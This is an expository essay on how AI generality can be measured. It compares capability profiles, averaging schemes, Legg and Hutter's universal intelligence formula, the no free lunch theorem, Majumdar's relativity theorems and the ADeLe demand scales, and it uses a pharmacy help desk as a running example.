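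### Google DeepMind's taxonomy and its human baseline

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Three of the researchers, including the company's co-founder Shane Legg, had also worked on the 2023 grid. The paper argues that earlier efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

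This list differs considerably from the 2025 one, although both come from research on the human mind. It has no heading for mathematics or speed, while attention and metacognition have their own. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and they would rather measure it across all the faculties.

Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks aimed at particular abilities. The tasks should be private, so that no developer can train on them, and an outside party should audit them. They should vary in format and difficulty, and include some that people find easy and machines find hard.
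2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms, state the uncertainty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

A system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties is a better all-rounder than most people. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching at least half of the sample, which is true for each faculty taken alone, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one person in a thousand. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but still well under half.

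The choice of comparison group also matters. A model that knows more medicine than 90% of adults who finished school may know much less than any pharmacist. For the help desk, the 2023 comparison with skilled adults is more useful, but the evaluator needs a separate sample of people for each skill.

The taxonomy by Burnell and colleagues was a more careful plan for measuring generality than its predecessors, but no real system had a profile when it came out. The paper illustrated the method with three hypothetical profiles. Good tests existed for some areas, such as perception and problem solving, though many were public and models might have seen the answers. The largest gaps in testing were in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In the announcement *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited outsiders to fill these gaps through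 a contest with $200,000 in prizes, and promised results for June 1.

Burnell and colleagues take nearly the opposite position on tools from Hendrycks and colleagues. They would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and customers will use the whole thing. They admit that this makes scores harder to interpret. If a system can search the internet, a test of its historical knowledge measures only how well it searches. A developer trying to find out why a model fails would want the tools switched off, while the pharmacy would want them on and set up exactly as they will be in the shop.

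### What an average hides

With ten scores in hand, it is tempting to combine them into one. Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and 5% on the tenth. There are three common ways to take the average:

- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten: (9 × 90 + 5) / 10 = 81.5%.
- The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root: (90⁹ × 5)^(1/10) ≈ 67.4%.
- The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals: 10 / (9/90 + 1/5) = 10 / 0.3 ≈ 33.3%.

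The same profile therefore scores high, middling or low depending on which of the three means is used, because they differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. If the developer raises the weak ability from 5% to 10%, the arithmetic mean rises by half a point, to 82%, and the harmonic mean rises from 33.3% to 50%. If the developer raises the nine strong abilities to 100% instead, the arithmetic mean rises to 90.5%, but the harmonic mean rises only to 34.5%.

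The right mean depends on the job. Someone who wants help with whatever the system is good at loses little from one weak ability, so the arithmetic mean suits them. If every task needs all ten abilities, the weakest one limits overall performance, and the harmonic mean is a better summary.

The 57% for GPT-5 is an arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that it lets excellent mathematics pay for a missing memory. He used a formula that contains all three means as special cases. Raise each score to a power *p*, take the ordinary average, then undo the power by taking the *p*-th root:

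AGI(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

This is the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Fourati averaged the results over all *p* from −1 to 1, so a system scores high only if it does well under both lenient and strict rules. GPT-4's score fell from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's fell from 58% (its total in the version of the table that Fourati used) to 24%.

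He found some support in other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and these scores are closer to his 24% than to 58%. For GPT-4, he compared the 7% with a score of about 6% on a different reasoning test. This evidence is thin because it covers only two models, uses a different test for each, and both models scored far higher on plenty of other tests.

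The new figures also depend heavily on the score of 0% for memory storage. Any zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, whatever the other nine scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny constant, but the score still has a large effect. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage, the same formula would have given it about 36% instead of 24%, while the arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a point. An evaluator who grades by hand in whole points can't reliably tell 0% from 1%, so a summary that depends so much on the difference is not very robust.

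How the abilities are divided also matters. McGrew's own list of sixteen broad abilities, reproduced in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, includes touch and smell, and treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two. If they had kept it as one and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have been scored on nine abilities, with a total of about 61%.

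Averaging can also hide weaknesses within a single ability. GPT-5's four points for memory retrieval were all for fluency, such as producing many ideas quickly. It got none of the four points available for avoiding made-up facts. Fourati recalculated the scores for the ten abilities from their parts using geometric means, and several, including hearing and vision, fell to nearly zero. He concluded that even his 24% was probably generous.

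Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired by having no long-term memory, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence. The pharmacy doesn't need an average to decide whether to clear a system. It can set a minimum for each ability the help desk uses and ignore the rest, such as telling which of two musical notes is higher.

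### Whether human categories fit machines

Using a profile means assuming that the listed abilities are real features of the thing being tested. There is good evidence for this in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and later researchers have found the same almost everywhere they looked. In a typical set of tests, one combined score accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people. This is why a pharmacist's exam can leave so much untested. If a model's abilities don't go together in the same way, a good answer to one test question is weaker evidence that it will answer the next one well.

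In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how strongly models' abilities correlate by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. For 19 models with results on the same five benchmarks, one combined score accounted for 90% of the variation. He cites an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac in which the figure was 66% across 591 models and 12 tests. By these figures, models' abilities correlate more strongly than people's do.

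Krakauer discusses a simple reason why models' scores on different benchmarks may rise together. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, they train on much the same text, and their developers all aim at the same benchmarks. Reading and long jump would also be strongly linked in a group of children aged five to fifteen, because both improve with age. To reduce this effect, he compared models released within shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The combined score accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that work through problems at length before answering. He takes this drop as a sign that models are starting to specialise.

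It is a weak sign, because the last group contained only four models. With so few, a single combined score has to account for at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks are unrelated. Krakauer calls his results provisional. The benchmarks were also rather alike, all written questions on general knowledge, science, mathematics or programming, so they could not show whether a model that is good at mathematics also remembers what a customer said yesterday. The table from *A Definition of AGI* suggests that it need not, since GPT-5 had ten points for mathematics and none for memory storage, a combination that would indicate a neurological disorder in a person.

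The categories could also fail to fit because a test may call on one ability in a person and a different one in a machine. Someone who reverses a list of numbers has to hold the list in mind, whereas a language model has the whole list in its input throughout. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but this may not mean what it would in a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a study that ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests designed for people. The ranking didn't match how the models behaved on corresponding tasks, and for sexism and racism it was roughly reversed. This result is less damaging for ability tests than for questionnaires, because attitudes are easier to misreport than abilities, and a model can't solve an equation by claiming to be good at algebra. But it is still a reason to check whether ability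 tests measure the same abilities in models as in people.

The researchers who build these profiles concede much of this. Morris and colleagues had already said in 2023 that researchers should check whether psychological tests suit computers before using them. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition don't matter for machines, and that machines will develop abilities with no human counterpart, such as perceiving the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They reply that their taxonomy describes only what a system can accomplish, not how, so a system that can't learn from experience lacks something people have, however it works internally. Hendrycks and colleagues add that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is no other source for the list of abilities.

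These replies work if the question is whether a machine has a person's range of abilities. They don't establish that two machines with the same reasoning score will do equally well at the same job, which is what a buyer wants to know. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to find out how each faculty relates to practical work. One would also need to know how much of each ability a given job requires. A test battery called ADeLe is meant to provide this information by rating questions and models on the same scales.

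Until then, the profile supplements testing on the job. Burnell and colleagues call it "absolutely critical" to test a system on the actual work before deploying it, and say that cognitive tests are no substitute. A profile also leaves out what they call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how willing it is to take risks. A system with a low total score can still be harmful. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI", a system able to engineer and produce a dangerous new pathogen, separately from AGI because such a system could arrive before AGI does.

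A profile can still help a buyer rule out some uses of a model before reading any test conversations. The pharmacy learns almost nothing from GPT-5's overall score of 57%, but the model's score of zero for avoiding made-up facts would have been reason enough not to let it answer questions about medicines without a reference table or a pharmacist to check it.

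## The case for treating generality as open-ended

On the third view, any list of abilities drawn up in advance, including a profile of ten, misses what is new about general-purpose models, which is that people can give them tasks their makers never thought of. But performance on "anything people might ask" is hard to measure, because a tester has to pick some tasks. Theorists have looked for a way to avoid that choice, and others have tried to prove that it can't be avoided.

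### Tasks nobody trained the model for

The best-known statement of this view is *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023), which compares the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it for many different jobs, and historians now count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The 2023 models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that later models would fix such flaws and that the important step, generality, had already happened.

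Agüera y Arcas and Norvig separate narrow from general systems by asking who thought of the task. A system trained on fifty tasks is still narrow in their sense, because its engineers chose all fifty. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples or just a description in the user's message, which researchers call in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest asking a model for "equiantonyms", which they define as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. "Give" and "take" would qualify. They also point out that large models can translate between two languages even if the training data contained no translations between them.

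A task a model was "not trained for" may be one its developers never planned for, or one its training text contained no examples of. Developers may never have planned for a model to summarise contracts, but it could still have learned to from thousands of contracts with summaries in the training text. The equiantonyms and the untaught language pairs are better evidence of generality, because the model has to combine things it learned separately. An outsider often can't tell which kind of task a model has succeeded at, because the training text covers almost anything people have written about online.

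Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also limit their claim to information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in ordinary language, and that have "quantifiable performance". Many of the help desk's conversations fail the last condition. For example, there is no agreed scale for grading the reply to a customer who asks how many sleeping pills would be too many. The claim is also only that models perform such tasks competently, which is a much lower standard than one dangerous answer in 100,000.

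Agüera y Arcas repeated the argument in September 2026, after Astra's release. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, language and reasoning are more separate. Some people with brain damage can no longer speak or understand words but can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks that language models don't have this clean separation, and that they can call on other programs where they are weak.

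Others have reached the same verdict. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported on a *Nature* commentary by four people, two of them philosophers, which concluded that generally intelligent systems already exist by reasonable standards. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who helped propose the ten-task test, rejected the 2023 claim within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He holds that language models learn to sound human without any idea of what they are saying. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that a critic can't require a system both to pass the test and to work in a particular way, and should improve the test if it lets through systems that don't deserve to pass. This seems right for someone clearing a system for use, but it means even the defenders of open-ended generality depend on somebody writing good tests.

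### Learning speed and undisclosed tasks

Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who revived the ambition to build AGI, gave Musser a different objection. Today's models are trained on most of the internet, but Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better.

Bach's complaint fits a definition that François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes account of what the system started with, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. Suppose two models write equally good letters to insurers, but one learned from 20 examples and the other from 20,000. They would score the same on a test of skill, but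 by Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent, unless its developer had already built in the insurers' forms. Under this definition, a developer can't get a high score just by adding training data. The same idea underlies the ARC puzzles, including the ARC-AGI-3 set that Astra attempted.

Before Chollet proposed his definition, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter asked in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. A pharmacy would hire the adult, because it cares about learning speed mainly when the work changes, for instance when it starts selling weight-loss injections. Even then, a pharmacy using an AI model would have to check what the model had learned. Chollet defines intelligence over "a scope of tasks", so someone has to choose the scope. Goldfeder and colleagues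 criticise him for this. Chollet says that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge chooses the tasks and keeps them secret. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, works through a computer with a browser, internet access and video calls. The judge designs several days of work, which might begin with training as a call-centre operator and continue with real calls and regular feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

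Ng wants secrecy because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any public test set. He adds that a fixed set measures only a narrow part of intelligence, whereas a judge can probe wherever they like. Judges in the original Turing test had this freedom too, but they looked for signs of humanity, while Ng's judges look for useful work. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, programs did well by imitating human typing errors.

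Keeping the tasks secret prevents training to the test, but the tasks are still limited to what the judge thinks of. A judge who has worked in offices will set office work. The test is also expensive, so there won't be many trials. Suppose a model passes ten different multi-day jobs out of ten. By the calculation the pharmacy used for its interaction checker, the tester can be 95% confident only that the model would fail fewer than about 26% of the jobs these judges tend to set. That result would be much better evidence of breadth than a high mark in a published exam, but it would not be enough to approve the model for another job.

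### A score over every computable environment

If any choice of tasks is arbitrary, one could try to include them all. Legg, who later worked on both of Google DeepMind's proposals for measuring generality, attempted this with Hutter. They collected dozens of definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* turns that sentence into a formula:

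Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, the system under test. At each step it sees everything that has happened so far and chooses an action.
- μ is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game, an exam or a day at the help desk can all take this form.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to 1 at most, so *V* lies between 0 and 1.
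- *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.
- *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Computer scientists call it the Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

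One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. Suppose a correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. An agent that always guesses "one" can expect a total of 0.5, because exactly one head comes up half the time. An agent that always guesses "none" can expect 0.25. The formula multiplies each agent's expected total by the weight of the coin game and adds it to that agent's weighted totals from every other environment.

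The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. Legg and Hutter's weighting likewise rewards agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the definition.

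The formula produces sensible scores in simple cases. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and the machine can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward will score higher, because it can exploit easy patterns in almost any environment.

Nobody can calculate the score, though. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggested testing an agent on a random sample of environments and replacing *K* with a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical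 definition that isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Legg and Hutter include every environment, so they don't have to choose which tasks to count, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each one. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats their formula as one of a large family of formulas in which an agent's score is the weighted sum of its results across environments.

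A small example shows how much can depend on the weights. Suppose systems A and B play three games. A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, while B scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. If the shortest programs for the games are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

- A: 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525
- B: 0.5/2 + 0.7/4 + 0.7/8 = 0.5125

A is slightly ahead. Now suppose the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits instead, so that the weights are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2:

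- A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/2 = 0.2625
- B: 0.5/8 + 0.7/4 + 0.7/2 = 0.5875

B now has more than twice A's score, although neither system has changed. A leads only when the first game carries more than 5/9 of the total weight.

Program lengths can change like this because a program is short or long only on a particular computer. One programming language might have a built-in command for drawing cards, so that a card game takes one line of code, while another needs a page. Legg and Hutter therefore have to name a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to measure every length. Any such machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to each length. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter in a program millions of bits long. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so much smaller changes can affect a ranking, including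 those in the example, where no length changed by more than two bits.

Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) called the measure "entirely subjective". Their argument uses AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They add an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and always gives the maximum otherwise. Then they choose a new machine on which this environment has 99.9% of the weight. The original AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, however foolishly it acts afterwards.

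The new machine doesn't have to be very different from the old one, since dividing all the old weights by a thousand is like adding about ten bits to every program. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any strategy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a machine under which that strategy is almost optimal.

In practice, no evaluator is likely to use such a machine and rank a system that does nothing above Astra. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they found no principled way to say which ones are natural. One could require the new machine to have a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to pick the standard. The example with A and B is more worrying because it doesn't depend on an unnatural machine. Two good systems with different strengths can swap ranks under two sets of weights that both look reasonable.

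The formula also covers less than it seems to. It includes every computable environment, but its weights add up to no more than 1, so environments beyond some point in the list have almost no effect on the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) puts the cut-off at around 100 bits. Almost all environments are more complex than that, so in practice an agent's score depends almost entirely on a finite list of very simple ones. A hundred bits is about as much information as twelve typed characters, which is too little to describe a pharmacy's customers.

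### The no free lunch theorem

A better choice of weights might still make one system the most general. The no free lunch theorem rules this out when every possible problem has equal weight. The best-known version, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, covers methods that search for the best of many options. A closely related version covers learning from examples.

Suppose a pharmacy has five pairs of drugs. It knows whether three of the pairs are dangerous and wants a program to predict the other two. There are four possible answers: both pairs are dangerous, both are safe, only the first is dangerous, or only the second is. Whatever the program predicts, it gets both pairs right under one answer, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so it averages one correct prediction out of two across the four answers. A program that uses everything known about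 pharmacology therefore has the same average as one that always predicts "safe".

The theorem extends this to any number of cases. Every learning method has the same expected error on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible ways the answers could turn out. The proof assumes that all these possibilities count equally and that only unseen cases count towards the score. So a method that beats its rivals on some problems must do worse than them on others.

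The usual reply is that real-world problems aren't drawn uniformly from all possible problems. If they were, a pharmacist who knew that ibuprofen is dangerous with one blood thinner could infer nothing about its danger with another. Nearly all the problems in the theorem's average lack patterns in this way. For example, a yes-or-no question that depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a patient has a complete table of answers with about a million entries, one for each combination of facts. Fewer than one in a thousand of the possible tables has a description even eleven bits shorter than the table, and the rest have essentially no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter excluded environments that no computer could simulate, partly because most of them would have little structure for an agent to learn from.

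This reply seems right, and it defeats the claim that the theorem makes broadly capable systems impossible. A system can do well on a huge range of real problems and badly on patternless ones that nobody will pose. But the reply also implies that a learner succeeds because it expects certain patterns, so calling it general assumes that future tasks will contain those patterns.

Goldfeder and colleagues use a second argument to reach a stronger conclusion. They say that a system with finite energy can spend almost none on each task if there are infinitely many tasks. This assumes that each task needs its own share of energy. Language models are a counterexample, because what a model learns about grammar or chemistry helps it with many tasks at once.

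### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) treats the argument about choosing tasks more formally. It defines AGI as a relation between five things: an agent, a family of tasks, a task distribution, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time, computing power and other resources. The agent must meet nine conditions, including breadth, learning from earlier tasks, robustness and staying within constraints. Majumdar offers several theorems and concludes that a claim of AGI that names no task distribution is undefined rather than false.

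The central theorem is that the same agent can count as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses two distributions, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. With a pass mark between the two scores, the agent passes under the first and fails under the second. This is valid for the conditions that set a pass mark, and it assumes only that the agent is better at some tasks than others. But nobody would test generality with a single task. The example of A and B makes the same point with three tasks and a less drastic change of distribution.

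Majumdar describes a second theorem, on fragility, as showing that "arbitrarily small" changes in the task distribution can make an agent lose its AGI status, but the proof usually needs a larger change. Suppose the breadth condition allows an agent to fail 5% of tasks. The proof mixes a task that the agent fails into the distribution until that task makes up more than 5% of the total. A tiny change is enough only if the agent was already failing almost 5%. An agent that fails 1% has some margin, which a tester can measure. There is a similar gap between claim and proof in the theorem on robustness, whose proof works only if the definition permits no failures.

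Majumdar also shows that if an adversary may choose any weights for a finite list of tasks, an agent's guaranteed average equals its score on its worst task, because the adversary can put all the weight on that task. He infers that no standard of AGI can hold across all distributions. This doesn't follow, because requiring a minimum score on every task is a standard that doesn't depend on the weights. System B scores at least 0.5 on every game, so it passes a threshold of 0.4 under any weights, while System A, whose worst score is 0.2, fails under some. Such a standard still depends on the list of tasks, though, and almost any system will fail something on a long enough list.

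The most ambitious result is that no computer program can certify AGI. It rests on Rice's theorem, from 1953. If some programs behave in a given way and others don't, no program can always decide correctly from another program's code whether it behaves that way. Majumdar argues that being an AGI is a property of this kind, so no program can decide it for every agent, and an AI system can't certify itself or its successors.

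Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's agents have limited time. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester can run the agent on each one until its time is up and record the scores, so the impossibility result doesn't apply to that case. Even where the theorem does apply, it rules out only an inspector that is right about every possible agent. A tester can still collect good evidence about one agent, as the pharmacy did by sampling 3,000 conversations.

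Majumdar's main conclusion still holds despite these problems, because it relies on few assumptions. Anyone who calls a system general should say which tasks they mean and how much each one counts. The same applies to people. A pharmacist is competent at the work that pharmacies actually get, and nobody withholds a licence because the pharmacist would fail at some other mix of work.

### Evaluating generality instead of intelligence

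In *On the Measure of a Model* (November 2025), Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard conclude that evaluators should base evaluations on generality rather than intelligence. They point to models that do better on the ARC puzzles without doing better on LMArena, which ranks models by which answers people prefer. High scores on the puzzles also did not reliably go with high scores on practical tasks. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should handle many tasks, that some fixed set of tasks is the right one, and that a real property called intelligence explains success. They argue that only the first is necessary.

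One paper defines generality as a model's expected score on a task drawn from a task distribution, which it calls a "task environment". To show that this requires no fixed list of tasks, it uses the example of three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and can't find one that fits.

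The comparison isn't quite fair, because the successful engineer knew that polo was on the programme and the one with the fixed list did not. If all three had known about polo, the fixed list would have done no harm. If the organisers had added fencing on the day, the first engineer's robot might have failed too. Dhar and colleagues ask only for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks at evaluation time". A sample has to be representative of something, so their proposal also depends on a choice of tasks, but it has the advantage that testers can revise the choice as use changes. The pharmacy could draw its sample from last month's conversations and draw a new one next month.

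They also want evaluators to consider more than a system's average score. A system that fails only the hardest tasks is much easier to rely on than one with the same average that fails some easy ones. So they plot success against difficulty and measure how widely a system's successes are spread around their average difficulty. Generality is 1 divided by this spread. Suppose tasks come in ten levels of difficulty. A system that solves levels 1 to 5 has a spread of √10, or about 3.2, and a generality of 0.32. A system that solves only levels 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 has a spread of √40, or about 6.3, and a generality of 0.16. Both solve five levels, but the first is more predictable and its generality is twice as high.

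The measure is useful for comparing systems that succeed equally often, but misleading when they differ in overall ability. A system that solves all ten levels has a spread of about 9.1 and a generality of only 0.11, the lowest of the three. The measure also needs a scale of difficulty that is valid for machines. On a human scale, a model that solves hard equations but miscounts the letters in a word would look erratic, when the scale may simply not match what machines find difficult.

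Dhar and colleagues argue that testing on *n* tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating a model's average performance by a factor of about √*n*, if the tasks are independent draws from the distribution. In their derivation, part of the error depends only on the number of tasks, so asking more questions per task doesn't remove it. A tester who asks the help desk a thousand questions about opening hours and a thousand about refunds will learn a lot about how it handles those two subjects, but almost nothing about how it handles letters to insurers. Spreading the same 2,000 questions over 200 kinds of request would give a much better estimate of how it will handle an unlisted request, provided that request comes from the same population.

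## Whether measured abilities predict success on new tasks

The pharmacy's estimates all depend on future requests resembling past ones. A tester could relax that condition if a model's abilities, measured on some tasks, predicted how well it would do on others. The limits of a general-purpose model would then be measurable, and the pharmacy could work out whether its help desk can handle questions about weight-loss injections before it starts selling them. If measured abilities don't predict performance on other tasks, a tester can vouch only for tasks like those already tested.

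The most detailed attempt to predict success on new tasks from measured abilities is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. ADeLe rates each question by how much of an ability it requires, called its demand level, and rates a model's ability by the level of demand it can handle.

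### Rating the questions

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, working out what other people believe, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. An atypical question is probably unlike anything the model saw in training. Volume reflects how long a question takes, which matters because ten easy sums marked as one question leave more room for error than a single sum. Zhou and colleagues also record how likely a random guess is to fail, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

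Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+", and its rubric describes every level and gives three sample questions for each. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. These proportions were largely guesses. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a way to replace them with estimates based on people's real test results, adjusted to the world's population with the help of a language model.

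The battery contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each question had to be rated on 18 scales, which required 289,944 ratings. Human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so the whole job would have taken them at least 2,900 hours. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, instead. On a sample of 900 ratings, GPT-4o's levels had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people had agreed on. All five had co-written the paper, so this check shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics much as their creators do, but not that the rubrics capture what makes a question hard for a machine.

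The ratings also show why a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also demands considerable skill on almost every other scale. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports that a model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more.

Some of the questions are close to a pharmacist's work. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* lists 411 questions on health and 20 on calculating a dose. But Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with one objectively right answer that a program could grade, which would exclude tasks like writing a letter to an insurer.

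### Rating the models

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on the battery. To rate a model on one scale, they took the questions that had no higher demand on any other scale, plotted the share the model answered correctly at each level, and fitted an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. Meta's large model Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It should fail about half the questions at that level, fewer at level 3 and fewer still at level 2. A pharmacy would want the demands of its questions to be well below the model's abilities, and how far below depends on how steep the curve is.

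Unlike an ordinary test score, this rating doesn't depend on how many hard questions the tester included. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of those science questions correctly. If a tester repeated the level 5 questions 500 times each, the model's score would drop below 40%, but its curve and its ability rating of 4.3 would stay the same.

Zhou and colleagues give an example that compares a model with a question on four scales. The model's abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and the question's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has more than enough ability on three scales, but on the second it has 2 where the question demands 4, so they predict failure and can identify the cause. Comparing averages would wrongly predict success, because the abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25.

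They made their main forecasts with a statistical program they call an assessor, instead of comparing the numbers directly. They trained a separate assessor for each model on that model's past successes and failures. The assessor takes a new question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, and outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly.

### How accurate the forecasts were

An assessor should give higher probabilities to the questions the model goes on to answer correctly. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly than to a randomly chosen question it failed. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly, with forecasts of 90%, 80% and 40%, and fails two, with forecasts of 60% and 30%.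 The correctly answered question has the higher forecast in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The probabilities should also be right on average, which is called calibration. If a model correctly answers 77 of the 100 questions for which the assessor forecast 80%, the gap is 0.03. The expected calibration error is the average of such gaps over all levels of forecast. An assessor needs both calibration and the ability to separate easy questions from hard ones, which AUROC measures. An assessor that forecasts the model's average score for every question can be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

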